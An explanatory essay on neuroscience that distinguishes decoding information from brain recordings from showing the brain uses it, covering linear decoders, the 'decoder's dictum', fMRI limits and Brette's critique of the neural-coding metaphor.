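# Decoding information from the brain versus showing that the brain uses it

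## What is neural decoding, and what does it leave open?

Neural decoding means estimating a variable, such as what a person is looking at or where an animal is about to move, from a recording of brain activity. A researcher might show a monkey lines at different tilts, record from its visual cortex, and fit a decoder, a statistical procedure that estimates the tilt from the activity on one trial. Neuroscientists have also decoded pictures, sounds, a rat's position in its enclosure, and decisions that an animal has not yet acted on. If the estimates are good on trials not used to fit the decoder, the recorded activity contains information about the variable. A good decoder does not show whether the rest of the brain extracts that information from the same activity or does anything with it.

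### What the recording gives

Neurons signal to one another mostly with spikes, brief electrical pulses that an electrode close to a cell picks up directly. Such recordings have become very large. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) combined recordings from 699 insertions of a thin multi-channel probe into the brains of 139 mice. These yielded 621,733 units, many of which mix spikes from several cells. Strict quality checks left 75,708 well-isolated neurons.

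Calcium imaging is less direct. Researchers load neurons with a fluorescent molecule that brightens when calcium enters the cell, as it does when the cell fires, and film the tissue through a microscope. They can record hundreds or thousands of cells at once, but the fluorescence lags behind the spikes and blurs together those that occur close in time.

Most work on human volunteers relies on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygenation in small blocks of tissue called voxels. No neuron receives a voxel's value as input. Logothetis, in *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI* (2008), calls the fMRI signal a surrogate. Voxels in the highly cited studies he surveyed averaged 55 cubic millimetres, enough to hold well over a million neurons. Voxels of 1 to 1.5 cubic millimetres still hold some 16,000 to 24,000 neurons, by the estimate in *Functional ultrasound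 neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades*. Logothetis also points out that the blood signal follows the input to an area and the processing inside it more closely than the spikes the area sends out.

All three methods give the researcher a list of numbers on each trial, one per neuron or voxel, written as a vector **r** = (r₁, …, r_N). For spikes, the numbers are usually counts in some time window, which discard the timing of spikes within the window. *Contribution of spike timing to the neural code* (Panzeri, Engel and Celotto, 2026) reviews measurements of how precisely spikes must be timed to keep all the information in them. The required precision is 2 to 5 milliseconds in the primary cortical area for touch and 10 to 100 milliseconds in the one for vision, so a count over half a second can lose information before any decoding begins.

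### Tuning, noise and a weighted sum

The response **r** varies when the same stimulus s is repeated. Its average over repeats is the tuning curve, **f**(s), which has one value per neuron for each stimulus. For example, a neuron in visual cortex that responds most strongly to vertical lines has a tuning curve that peaks at vertical.

Decoding depends on how responses scatter around their average as well as on the average itself. The noise covariance, Σ, describes this scatter in a table with a row and a column for every neuron. Its diagonal holds each neuron's trial-to-trial variance, and the other entries measure how much two neurons vary together around their averages. In symbols, Σ = ⟨**rr**ᵀ | s⟩ − **f**(s)**f**(s)ᵀ, where the angle brackets mean an average over trials with the stimulus held at s. "Noise" here means any variation that the stimulus does not explain, including a drop in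 every neuron's count caused by drowsiness.

A linear decoder multiplies each response by a weight and adds up the results: **w**ᵀ**r** = w₁r₁ + … + w_N r_N. To choose between two stimuli it compares the sum with a threshold. To estimate a continuous variable near some reference value s₀, the usual formula is the one in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*:

ŝ = **w**ᵀ(**r** − **f**(s₀)) + s₀

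The variance of this estimate is **w**ᵀΣ**w**, so the error depends on how noisy each neuron is and on how the neurons vary together. *A general decoding strategy explains the relationship between behavior and correlated variability* uses the weights that minimise the squared error, **w** = Σ⁻¹**f**′ / (**f**′ᵀΣ⁻¹**f**′), where **f**′ is the slope of the tuning curves. The denominator is called the linear Fisher information, and it is the inverse of the smallest variance an unbiased linear estimate can reach. In the numerator, **f**′ gives weight to neurons whose average response changes with the stimulus, and Σ⁻¹ corrects for noise that they share.

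### Two neurons and two stimuli

A toy example with invented spike counts shows the whole procedure. Stimulus A is a line tilted left, and stimulus B is a line tilted right. The experimenter records two neurons on sixteen trials and sets eight of the trials aside for later.

| Trials | Counts (neuron 1, neuron 2) | r₁ − r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Training, A | (6, 7) (8, 7) (12, 13) (14, 13) | −1, 1, −1, 1 |
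| Training, B | (10, 7) (12, 7) (16, 13) (18, 13) | 3, 5, 3, 5 |
| Test, A | (9, 10) (13, 12) (7, 6) (11, 12) | −1, 1, 1, −1 |
| Test, B | (15, 12) (11, 8) (17, 16) (14, 9) | 3, 3, 1, 5 |

On the training trials, neuron 1 averages 10 spikes for A and 14 for B, but its counts overlap so much that no single threshold sorts more than six of the eight trials correctly. Neuron 2 averages 10 spikes for both, and its counts are identical in the two conditions, so on its own it can't distinguish A from B.

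The decoder can also use the covariance between the neurons. For either stimulus, neuron 1 has a variance of 10, neuron 2 has a variance of 9, and their covariance is 9, so they rise and fall almost in step. Multiplying the inverse of Σ by the difference between the two average responses, (4, 0), gives weights of (4, −4). Only the ratio of the weights matters for classification, so we can use **w** = (1, −1), which subtracts neuron 2's response from neuron 1's. The average of r₁ − r₂ is 0 for A and 4 for B, so the natural threshold is 2. The averages are still 4 spikes apart, but the variance has dropped from 10 for neuron 1 alone to 1 for the difference, and all eight training trials fall on the correct side of the threshold.

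The same weights and threshold classify seven of the eight test trials correctly, missing only the B trial with counts (17, 16). That is decent, but random guessing would do at least as well about 3.5 per cent of the time, which is why real experiments use hundreds of trials.

Neuron 2 carries no information about the stimulus by itself, but it got as large a weight as neuron 1 because including it in the sum cancels the noise the two cells share. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2019) describes the same arrangement with two voxels and warns against treating a decoder's weights as a map of where the information is.

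### Training trials and test trials

The experimenter sets aside eight trials because a decoder has one adjustable weight per neuron. With more neurons than trials, some set of weights will nearly always sort the training trials perfectly, even if the experimenter shuffles the labels first, so accuracy on the training trials proves very little. Experimenters usually address this with cross-validation. They split the trials into parts, fit the decoder on all but one, test it on the one left out, repeat until every part has been tested, and average the results.

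The test set also limits what a decoder's success can show. Suppose a researcher trains a decoder on brain responses to one photograph of a cat and one of a dog, then tests it on new presentations of the same two photographs. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that it should succeed even with activity from the retina, because any two distinct images produce distinct patterns there. Success would show only that the activity differs between the two pictures. To support a claim about cats and dogs, the researcher would need to test the decoder on animals that were absent from the training set, and a decoder using retinal activity would be expected to fail that test.

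### Decoding and encoding

An encoding model predicts the activity **r** from a description of the stimulus or task, the reverse of what a decoder does. Meshulam and colleagues used both approaches with their mice, which had to turn a small wheel to bring a picture from the left or right of a screen to its centre. For decoding, they predicted the picture's side from a fitted weighted sum of spike counts in the first 100 milliseconds after it appeared, in one example using 40 neurons from primary visual cortex. For encoding, they modelled each cell's activity as a sum of time courses locked to the picture, the wheel movement and the reward, and measured how much worse the fit became without the picture's contribution.

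The mice chose correctly on about 81 per cent of trials, so the side of the picture and the direction of the turn usually went together. A decoder could therefore predict the picture's side better than chance from a region whose activity reflected only the upcoming turn. Meshulam and colleagues note this limitation in their own decoding maps, and they ran a separate single-cell analysis that holds the other variables fixed.

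Visual processing runs from the picture to the brain activity, while a decoder that infers the picture from the activity works in the opposite direction. Kriegeskorte and Douglas conclude that such a decoder is a tool for finding information and a poor model of what the brain computes. They make an exception for decoders that predict the animal's responses, including its mistakes, because these work in the same direction as the brain's processing.

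The term "neural decoding" can be confusing because some neuroscientists use it for the step in which later brain areas extract information from earlier ones, as the introduction to *Granger sensori-behavioral functional taxonomy of neuronal ensemble activity* does. The argument is much easier to follow if "decoder" means the experimenter's procedure and "readout" means what later stages of the brain extract.

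### When the brain's readout does not matter

These problems don't matter for brain–machine interfaces, a major use of decoding, which turn recorded activity into commands for a cursor or a robotic arm. An interface succeeds if the cursor goes where the user wants, so engineers can pick whatever method predicts best. *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* (Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) compared methods on recordings from monkey motor cortex, monkey somatosensory cortex (which handles touch and body sense) and rat hippocampus. Neural networks and combinations of several models beat the traditional filters. One of those filters, the Kalman filter, has a built-in assumption that movement is smooth, which doesn't come from the recorded neurons. This assumption is useful in a prosthetic, but in a study of what information the neurons carry, it makes it harder to tell how much of the decoder's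 accuracy comes from the neurons.

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) observe in *Decoding the Brain* that researchers who work on brain-computer interfaces draw no conclusions about neural function from their decoders. They argue that cognitive neuroscientists are usually in no better position to do so, and that many still infer what neural activity represents from what a decoder can recover from it. They call this inference the "decoder's dictum".

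### Whose weights?

In the toy example, the experimenter knew which trials were A and which were B, and could use those labels to work out that the decoder should subtract neuron 2's spike count. The brain's own weights are the strengths of the connections that neurons 1 and 2 make onto later cells, and the recording does not show them. Suppose a later cell receives both neurons through equal, excitatory connections. Its input is then r₁ + r₂, which averages 20 for A and 24 for B. With a threshold of 22, it sorts four of the eight training trials correctly, no better than guessing, although the decoder got a perfect score from the same spike counts.

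A weighted sum is at least something a single neuron can plausibly compute, and this is much of the appeal of linear decoders. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, note that researchers often call linearly decodable information an "explicit representation", with the tacit assumption that downstream neurons do use it. That assumption runs together several facts that can come apart:

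- The information is present: some decoder recovers the variable from the activity.
- A readout could extract it: later neurons receive the right signals and can perform the operation.
- A readout does extract it: the actual connections perform that operation.
- Behaviour depends on it: the animal would act differently if this activity carried something else.

Decoding accuracy is evidence about whether neural activity contains a piece of information, and success with a linear decoder is some evidence that the brain could extract it. The information counts as used only when the brain actually extracts it and behaviour, or at least some later processing, depends on the result.

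*Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception* (Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) describes a case in which neural activity contains information that the brain cannot use. Two neurons both fire their first spike early for a green stimulus and late for a blue one. An experimenter who knows when the stimulus appeared can add the two delays and tell the colours apart. If a later circuit has no independent signal for that moment, it can use only the difference between the two spike times, which is unrelated to colour. The circuit's output would still influence the animal's choices, so the two neurons' activity would carry information about both the stimulus and the choice, but the stimulus information would not help the animal choose correctly.

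Information can also reach a readout, and even matter there, without driving the behaviour in question. Glaser and colleagues give the example of somatosensory cortex, where signals about a movement can arrive before the movement begins because motor cortex sends a copy of its commands. A decoder could predict the movement from that activity, and somatosensory cortex might well use the copy, but motor cortex would be driving the arm. Panzeri and colleagues make the general point with two areas, one that informs the choice and another that merely receives the same information from the first. Recordings from the second area can show every statistical link to stimulus and choice expected of the first. To distinguish them, they propose setting the activity of one area directly, independently of the other, and seeing whether the choice changes.

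## Does successful decoding show that a brain area represents something?

The decoder's dictum, as Ritchie and colleagues word it, is that successful decoding is strong evidence of what a pattern of activity represents. For them, a representation is an internal state that carries information and plays its role in the system because of that information. The colour of a driver's knuckles carries information about how tightly the driver grips the wheel, but it has no effect on the steering, so it is not a representation in this sense. Inferring that the brain uses information because the information is present therefore needs a further argument.

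### The argument for the dictum

Researchers seldom spell the argument out, so Ritchie and colleagues reconstructed it from the literature. It has four premises:

- If a decoder can tell two conditions apart from the activity, then information about the conditions is latent in that activity.
- If a population of neurons represents something, then some procedure must be able to decode it, because later stages of the brain have to.
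- A state represents what it carries information about, provided the information is in a format that the system can use.
- Linear decoders resemble the brain's own readout closely enough to stand in for it.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The second goes from representation to decodability, the reverse of the dictum, so it can't establish the dictum alone. The third links information to representation on the condition that the information is in a usable format, and the fourth is meant to show that this condition is met. The reasoning is that a single neuron can plausibly compute a weighted sum, so it could extract whatever a linear classifier can, and the format must therefore be usable.

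Ritchie and colleagues reject the fourth premise. They start by noting that neuroscientists already reject the same argument for nonlinear decoders. Kamitani and Tong, who decoded the orientation of lines from fMRI in 2005, warned that the results of a flexible nonlinear method may reflect the method more than the neurons. A powerful enough decoder could decode almost any feature from an area's activity, including features the brain itself could never extract. Linear decoders seemed safe because they are much more limited.

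Linear decoders are also "informationally greedy." Training adjusts their weights to use any difference between the conditions that improves accuracy, whether or not the brain uses that difference. Even in primary visual cortex (V1), where neuroscientists know a good deal about how cells respond to orientation, they have disagreed for years about what fMRI decoders pick up. In 2014, Davis and colleagues simulated fMRI data that contained only a univariate signal, one with no distinctive pattern across voxels. A pattern classifier reliably decoded the signal even though a conventional analysis missed it.

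Much of the fourth premise's appeal comes from the word "resemble". In the previous section's toy example, the decoder and the later cell both computed linear sums, but only the decoder's sum separated the stimuli. A linear decoder resembles a neuron in the kind of sum it computes, but the dictum requires the decoder's inputs and weights to resemble those of a particular set of neurons.

### The retina argument

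The argument needs a condition about format because the mere presence of information is far too weak a requirement. The clearest demonstration is the retina, an example Ritchie and colleagues take from a 2014 article by Cox. All the visual system's information about the current image comes through the retina, and later processing can lose some of it but cannot add to it.

Information theory makes this exact. The mutual information between a stimulus S and a response R is I(S;R) = H(S) − H(S|R), where H(S) measures the uncertainty about the stimulus beforehand and H(S|R) the uncertainty that remains once the response is known. If the cortical response C depends on the stimulus only through the retinal response R, then

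I(S;C) ≤ I(S;R)

The inequality leaves out what the animal remembers or expects, which can also help it guess the stimulus.

If a brain area represented everything it carried information about, the retina would represent faces, kitchens and every other visible thing, and decoding faces from a patch of cortex would show nothing special about that patch. Cortex can't add visual information to what the retina sends it, so Cox concluded that vision must change the format of that information so that a later neuron can easily read out what the animal needs.

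Suppose, for example, that an animal has two light sensors, each giving 0 or 1, and needs to know whether they match. No weighted sum with a threshold can separate matches from mismatches. For mismatches to land above the threshold θ, each weight must exceed θ, and θ must be at least 0 so that (0, 0) doesn't land above it. But then the sum of the weights also exceeds θ, so (1, 1) is wrongly classed as a mismatch. Putting matches above the threshold fails for a similar reason. A cell that responds with the size of the difference between the sensors solves the problem, because it gives 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and any threshold in between separates the two. If the four input patterns are equally likely, the cell carries one bit of information and the sensors carry two, but the cell's format suits this task much better.

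The retina argument defeats any version of the dictum that allows every kind of decoder. A version restricted to linear decoders survives, since a linear decoder trained on retinal activity should fail to tell new cats from new dogs. But that version depends entirely on the fourth premise, which greed undermines.

Trusting only the area where decoding works best would not save the dictum. Ritchie and colleagues cite a study of visual motion by Seymour and colleagues, whose fMRI decoder was right 86 per cent of the time in V1 and 65 per cent in V5/MT+. Yet neuroscientists have long known that V5/MT+ is specialised for motion, and most of its cells respond selectively to direction, compared with fewer than half of those in V1. Ranking the areas by decoding accuracy would put them in the wrong order.

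### Who receives the signal?

De-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, describe the same gap using Claude Shannon's information theory, in which a transmitter sends signals over a channel to a receiver. They argue that decoding studies usually treat the experimenter as the receiver ("experimenter-as-receiver"), but that neuroscience needs to know what the rest of the brain can receive ("cortex-as-receiver").

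In their example, a thermostat's temperature gauge sends current along a wire to a heater. The heater might stay on for as long as current flows, switch between on and off each time a current passes, or respond only to the timing of pulses. Someone measuring the current could get the same reading in all three cases, even though its effect on the heater would be different in each.

The brain's retinotopic maps are a close parallel. Neighbouring points on the retina drive neighbouring patches of V1, so an experimenter can work out from a scan where in the visual field an object was. Neurons elsewhere in the brain receive spikes from V1, but nothing in a spike indicates which patch it came from or which patches are next to it. De-Wit and colleagues cite a brain-damaged patient known as DF, whose V1 maps researchers can still reconstruct although DF is severely impaired at judging where objects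 are relative to one another. Another patient, AG, has maps that look normal but fails to detect things across a large part of the visual field. These cases show that an experimenter can read a location from V1 activity even when the patient lacks normal spatial vision. The damage may lie after V1, however, so a healthy brain may still use the layout of its maps.

A linear decoder applied to V1 may also compute a weighted sum that no cell in V2, the next visual area, could compute. A V2 cell takes its input from a small region of V1, while fMRI decoders often combine voxels from all of V1. But cells in later visual areas have wider inputs.

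Shannon's theory doesn't support De-Wit and colleagues' further claim that there is no objective information without a receiver. The formula for I(S;R) contains only the probabilities of stimuli and responses, so anyone who knows those can calculate it, whether or not anything receives the signal.

Their second example, encryption, shows where the receiver does matter. A sender scrambles a message by combining each of its bits with a bit from a random key. The mutual information between the message and the scrambled text is zero, but the mutual information between the message and the text together with the key equals all the information in the message. The amount depends on which signals are available, and a receiver with the key has one more signal. Shannon's theory sets a limit that no receiver can beat and proves that some way of decoding gets close to that limit over many uses of the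 channel. It doesn't establish whether any actual receiver decodes that way. So the conclusion of de-Wit and colleagues holds, because the cortex could be extracting all of the mutual information that an experimenter measures, or none of it.

In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether a response is "sensitive" to a feature from whether it is "functional". A response is more sensitive the closer I(s;r)/H(s) is to 1, and they note that researchers often approximate this quantity by a decoder's accuracy. A response is functional if it makes the information available to other processes in the brain, a causal claim that needs its own evidence. An area can therefore be sensitive without being functional if activity merely spills over into it from another area.

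### Living or small?

Even when the brain uses the information a decoder found, the experimenter may mislabel it. In *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, Gessell, Geib and De Brigard imagine a neuroscientist who trains a classifier to separate brain responses to pictures of living and non-living things. A colleague later finds the pictures without their labels, notices that some show small things and the rest large ones, and trains a classifier on size. It works just as well, because every living thing in the set happens to be small. The two scientists could therefore reach different conclusions about what the same brain patterns represent.

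The 2001 study by Haxby and colleagues that made multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA) popular reported distinct patterns for faces, cats, bottles, chairs and other objects in ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain. Konkle and colleagues later found that patterns in much the same region also differ with an object's real-world size and whether it is animate. A "bottle" pattern might therefore be a pattern for small inanimate things.

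The obvious remedy is a better set of pictures, with large animals and small tools. Pohl and colleagues illustrate this with apples. If all the red apples in an experiment are ripe and all the green ones unripe, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. Adding a variety that stays green when ripe lets the experimenter hold colour fixed and test whether any information about ripeness remains. Gessell and colleagues accept that this is the best practice, but insist that the new set could always contain another confound. They are right, but the same is true of almost any experiment on what a neuron responds to. They concede that their objections probably apply to most other imaging methods, and say they single out MVPA because its advocates promised more.

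Gessell and colleagues next object that a decoder's mistakes are a poor guide to errors in the brain's representations. A person who takes a distant cat for a dog still represents the animal, but wrongly. If the classifier labels that trial "dog", the experimenter counts the label as a mistake, although the classifier may have correctly decoded what the brain took the animal to be. The classifier may also have chosen the wrong label for reasons unrelated to the brain's error. One of their reviewers suggested analysing the trials on which participants answered wrongly, which seems a good idea. Gessell and colleagues are sceptical because people also answer wrongly when they are tired or press the wrong button, but they admit that this reply is not decisive.

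Gessell and colleagues also find problems with using decoding to support a weaker notion of representation, on which an activity pattern represents whatever it reliably occurs with. A classifier trained on cats and dogs ignores what the two share, such as being alive and furry, and relies on what separates them, such as friendliness. It may therefore label a teddy bear, which is friendly, as a dog with high confidence. It can't confidently classify a rabbit that is equally friendly and aloof, although a rabbit is far more like a cat or a dog than a teddy bear is. In a memory experiment, an ambiguous classifier output could mean that the participant recalled both items or neither. Adding a neutral third class helps, and by their account it's now hard to publish without one.

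### What decoding does establish

Kriegeskorte and Douglas make the best case for decoding, though it is limited. Other statistical tests can also show that information is present, but many of them give false positives if the noise doesn't have the distribution they assume. A decoder with wrong assumptions performs worse on the test data, so it tends to miss information rather than falsely detect it. Unlike models that treat each voxel separately, decoders can also cancel noise that voxels share, as in the toy example. A successful linear decoder shows that a downstream neuron *could* read out the information if it received input from enough of the pattern.

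Whether some neuron receives that input remains an open question. Kriegeskorte and Douglas agree that calling the information a representation also claims that the activity serves to convey it to other regions. They think researchers make this claim too easily, especially about the senses, and cite both Ritchie and colleagues and de-Wit and colleagues on this point.

De-Wit and colleagues expected critics to say that nobody held the dictum, and the defenders' concessions might seem to support that charge. Ritchie and colleagues answered it by quoting published statements. Hung and colleagues wrote in 2005 that their method "can be used to characterize the information represented in a cortical area". In 2007 Kriegeskorte himself, with Bandettini, defined decoding as "the reading out of representational content from measured activity". Gessell and colleagues also cite a 2014 review in which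 Haxby and colleagues write that fMRI researchers can now "ask what information is represented in a region".

Some of this may be shorthand, and Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that some decoding studies never draw the inference, such as those that use decoding only to show that attention or expectation affects V1. The 2007 definition is harder to excuse because it makes the dictum part of the word's meaning. Researchers who use these methods also make this complaint. *Neural representation of phonological wordform in temporal cortex*, a 2024 study of how the brain stores the sounds of words, mentions a "tendency to equate decodability with encoding or representation".

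Weiskopf, in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, draws a distinction that explains why the mistake is tempting. In a predictive inference from brain activity to a mental process, the activity is a reliable sign of the process, as a raised level of a certain form of haemoglobin is a sign of diabetes. In a functional inference, the activity is a sign of the process because the area's job is to carry it out. An area that only receives a copy of the signal, like the second area in Panzeri and colleagues' example, supports a predictive inference as well as the area that carries out the process does, but it doesn't support a functional one. Weiskopf adds in *What Decoding Can't Do* that classifiers have no built-in way to track causal direction and work just as well from effect to cause.

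The same summary mentions a study that decoded reinforcement, the processing of rewards and penalties, from 30 per cent of all voxels, spread over nearly every major division of the brain. This bears directly on the dictum, which speaks of strong evidence and not of proof. How strong the evidence is depends on a ratio:

P(decoding succeeds | the area represents the variable) / P(decoding succeeds | it does not)

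Suppose, with invented numbers, that one area in five represents some variable, and that decoding succeeds in 90 per cent of those areas. If it also succeeds in 60 per cent of the others, a success raises the probability that an area represents the variable from 20 per cent to about 27. If it succeeds in only 5 per cent of the others, the probability rises to about 82 per cent. Ritchie and colleagues reject as false the dictum that successful decoding is strong evidence of representation. A milder verdict would be that its truth depends on how often decoding succeeds in areas that don't represent the variable, which decoding studies alone can't establish. For variables that can be decoded from almost every area, both verdicts imply much the same thing, that success is weak evidence of representation.

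### When decoding fails

Researchers also infer from a failed decoder that an area doesn't represent a variable. Kravitz, Peng and Baker could decode the spatial layout of scenes, but not their category, from the parahippocampal place area, a region that responds strongly to places. They took this as support for the view that the area represents layout and not meaning. Their success with layout shows that the data weren't simply bad, but de-Wit and colleagues point out that a few highly selective neurons could carry the category without detectably affecting the voxels.

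Gessell and colleagues list several reasons decoding can fail in an area that does carry the information. The pictures may be a poor sample, or the area may respond to moving animals but not to still images. The classifier may be the wrong kind, such as one that draws a straight boundary when only a curved one would separate the responses. A voxel also averages over so many neurons that the signals from two intermingled groups with opposite preferences can cancel out.

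Dubois, de Berker and Tsao tested the last possibility in 2015 by comparing fMRI with single-neuron recordings in the face patches of macaques, small areas rich in cells that respond to faces. The direction in which a face was turned could be decoded from both the fMRI signal and the neurons. In the anterior patches, the identity of the face could not be decoded from fMRI, although individual neurons there distinguished identities strongly. De-Wit and colleagues explain that this is probably because cells preferring different faces are evenly mixed, so no voxel responds more strongly to any one face. They add that the single-neuron result needs the same caution as any other decoding success, since nobody had yet shown that other areas receive and use those differences in firing.

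## Is "neural code" a misleading description of what neurons do?

Critics of the decoder's dictum mostly accept that neural activity is a code and ask whether the rest of the brain can read it. The theoretical neuroscientist Romain Brette questions the coding metaphor itself. In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018), he argued that it is often misleading and can't support a theory of how the brain works. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with 27 commentaries.

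### From correspondence to cause

In the technical sense, a code is a correspondence that an experimenter observes, such as a neuron's tuning curve for tilted lines. Brette accepts that neurons have codes in this sense. His critics Barack and Jaegle (2019) write in *Codes, Functions, and Causes* that he refuses to treat such a code as a representation or to grant it a causal role in the brain.

"This neuron encodes tilt" can be shorthand for a tuning curve. It is easy to move from there to "the next area decodes the tilt" without noticing that this describes a mechanism, for which the tuning curve is little evidence. Brette thinks people have moved from literal description to metaphor whenever they write that the brain decodes, reads or interprets a code.

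A correspondence between cells' firing and some quantity is not enough to show that the cells encode it. Heart cells, for example, also fire spikes, and they fire faster when an animal runs, so an experimenter could estimate running speed from them. Two commentators, Schultz and Gava, agreed that it would be wrong to say heart cells encode speed, because this wouldn't be a "reasonable coding analysis". Brette (2019) replied to the commentaries in *Neural coding* that what makes such an analysis reasonable is precisely what needs explaining.

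### A case from hearing

Brette's most telling example comes from his own field, the study of how animals locate sounds. Humans and many other mammals judge whether a high-pitched sound is to the left or right mainly from the difference in its intensity at the two ears. An algorithm for this would subtract one intensity from the other, so researchers looked for neurons that do the same. In the lateral superior olive, a small structure in the brainstem, they found cells whose firing rate rose or fell steadily with the difference. For several decades the accepted account was that these cells encode the intensity difference and that the auditory system infers the sound's position from it.

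A few researchers noticed that the cells' firing also changed with the sound's overall level, its mix of frequencies, and the difference in its arrival time at the two ears. In 2018, Franken, Joris and Smith found that experimenters had been recording interneurons by mistake. Earlier recordings had missed the principal neurons, which send their output to other areas and fire only briefly in response to sounds from one side.

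A decoder trained on the interneurons would have estimated the intensity difference well. But the interneurons didn't carry the structure's output to other areas, although they may have influenced the cells that did. Brette argues that few people questioned the recordings because the coding story was so compelling. That seems a plausible explanation for why the error lasted so long, but it's a weaker argument against codes in general, because the mistake was about which cells the electrodes had picked up, and more careful recording corrected it. The title of the 2018 article still calls the structure an "interaural sound level detector".

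### The context that a spike count leaves out

Brette's more general complaint is that a tuning curve holds only under the conditions of the experiment, and the spike count doesn't indicate what those conditions were. For example, if a hypothetical V1 neuron fires 40 spikes for a vertical line and 20 for a tilted one, and halving the contrast halves both counts, then 20 spikes could mean either a tilted line at full contrast or a vertical line at half contrast. The experimenter can tell which it was only by knowing the contrast, which can't be determined from the count alone.

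A second neuron can solve this particular problem. If it fires 20 spikes for vertical lines and 40 for tilted ones at full contrast, and half as many at half contrast, then neuron 1 fires more than neuron 2 for vertical lines and less for tilted ones at either contrast. Real V1 neurons behave somewhat like this. Pohl and colleagues report that contrast changes the height of a neuron's tuning curve but not its preferred orientation, and Berens and colleagues could decode orientation from a V1 population regardless of contrast.

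Other effects of context are harder to cancel. V1 tuning curves also change with the task, as cells become sensitive to whatever features the animal needs for it. In a review of this work, Gilbert and Li suggested that higher areas can interpret V1's output because they sent the instruction for the calculation that produced it. Brette asks what happens when a neuron receives feedback from several higher areas at once, and what coordinates those areas. Pohl and colleagues suggest a less awkward reading, that the brain may represent some features only when it has to. Either way, the changes rule out a fixed dictionary from spike counts to stimuli, but the activity could still carry information about the stimulus in a given context. Pohl and colleagues accept that researchers always measure that information relative to an experimental setup.

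### Who has the decoding rule?

Brette's next objection would apply even if neurons had perfectly stable tuning curves. A code carries information only for a reader who knows what its symbols stand for. The experimenter knows this because they chose the stimuli, but the neurons receive only spikes. If some inner reader translates the spikes into a perception of a line, that reader already has the ability the theory was supposed to explain. The commentators Mirski and Bickhard call the result an infinite regress of interpreters.

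de-Wit, Ekroll and colleagues (2019), in *Is information theory, or the assumptions that surround it, holding back neuroscience?*, replied that information theory is not at fault. They blamed the assumptions that neuroscientists bring to it. Besides neglecting the receiver, researchers concentrate on decoding parts and often assume that perception is veridical, meaning true to the world. On this view, neuroscience should keep the theory and ask what the cortex can receive.

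Brette thinks this keeps the mistake, because "decoding" is what the experimenter does when turning activity back into a stimulus value, and the brain never turns its activity back into a tilt in degrees. He is right about that, but a readout doesn't need to do so. Another commentator, Merker, gives the genetic code as an example of a true code. Cells translate triplets of nucleotides into amino acids using molecules that match each triplet to its amino acid, and nothing in the cell understands the rule. In the same way, a neuron excited by one V1 cell and inhibited by another could respond to vertical lines without any inner reader. This removes the regress for a readout that drives behaviour, but it doesn't explain how activity comes to be *about* a line, or why seeing one feels like anything.

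Brette's objection is harder to answer when neurons adapt. Many sensory neurons fire less over time while the stimulus stays the same. Researchers sometimes describe this as a way to send more information, since it keeps the neuron sensitive to changes. Brette points out that only a receiver that knows how the code has shifted can use that extra information. The experimenter can measure the new tuning curve, but the next stage in the brain has no separate access to the stimulus. Anyone who thinks the brain decodes these cells must explain how the readout keeps up with them. Brette's demand for a perfect match seems too strong, because an animal needs only to act well enough. But decoding accounts still need that explanation, and a high decoding score doesn't provide it, because the experimenter can retrain the decoder whenever the tuning changes.

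He suggests instead that perceptual systems build information from the relations between sensory signals and the animal's actions. The animal could then at least check its own interpretation, since acting on a wrong one would tend to produce the wrong result.

### Spikes as events that do things

Brette thinks that neuroscientists who talk about codes unknowingly picture the brain as passing messages, which can wait to be read and are not changed by reading. He calls this picture a bureaucracy. One clerk looks at an image and fills in a form marked "orientation". The form goes to a second clerk, who fills in another form at some unspecified time. A spike, by contrast, happens at a particular moment, affects the cells it reaches, and is gone.

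Brette uses the stretch reflex as an example. When something stretches a muscle, a sensory neuron fires and excites a motor neuron, which makes the muscle contract. Someone explaining the reflex in terms of coding would look for a code for stretch in the sensory neuron and a subtraction in the motor neuron. Brette thinks it is enough to show that the neurons and the muscle form a loop that settles at a stable point.

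Barack and Jaegle object to Brette's conclusions about causation. In the target article, he wrote that a function belongs to the organism as a whole, not to its components. They reply that biologists assign functions to parts all the time, as when they say that the heart circulates blood. They also argue that a chain from stimulus to encoder to decoder to action is compatible with a brain full of loops. Each link can be one-way even if the links form a circle, and engineers routinely approximate continuous, circular systems with repeated one-way steps.

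Brette answers with the example of three gears that all touch one another. Touching gears must turn in opposite directions, so any two of them could turn, but the three together are stuck. If one goes clockwise, the other two must both go anticlockwise, which they can't do because they also touch. He concludes that studying local relations in isolation is the wrong way to understand a system. It isn't obvious that this defeats Barack and Jaegle, since applying the pairwise rule to all three contacts reveals the jam. It does count against the usual coding claim, which relates a stimulus to one group of neurons and leaves out the rest of the loop. The two sides are fairly close on functions, because Brette accepts that components have a role in the system and asks researchers to study how they interact.

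Another commentator, Roberto Gulli, took Brette to be warning that correlation is not causation, and proposed a checklist of further tests for establishing a cause. Jones and Kording similarly wanted researchers to supplement correlation with intervention. Brette replied with the example of a parking lot that has ten spaces for twelve employees. People who arrive early find a space, and any one person who starts coming earlier will find one too. Observation and intervention therefore both support the conclusion that arrival time causes success in parking. The boss concludes that everybody should get up earlier, but two people would still be without a space.

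Brette takes this example to show that a checklist can't reveal how a system works, but it supports a narrower conclusion. As he concedes, arrival time does determine whether one person can park. The boss's mistake is to generalise from changing one employee's arrival time to changing all twelve, and an experiment that changed all twelve would expose it. Similarly, the effects of silencing or stimulating a few neurons may not generalise to the whole circuit.

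### What Brette leaves standing

Some commentators took Brette to be rejecting representations altogether, which he denies. A cat can hear a click lasting a ten-thousandth of a second and then turn its eyes towards the source. The sound is over by then, so the cat can't be adjusting its head until the sound is equally loud in both ears. Its behaviour depends on a position its ears no longer receive any signal about, and Brette accepts that a theory must explain this.

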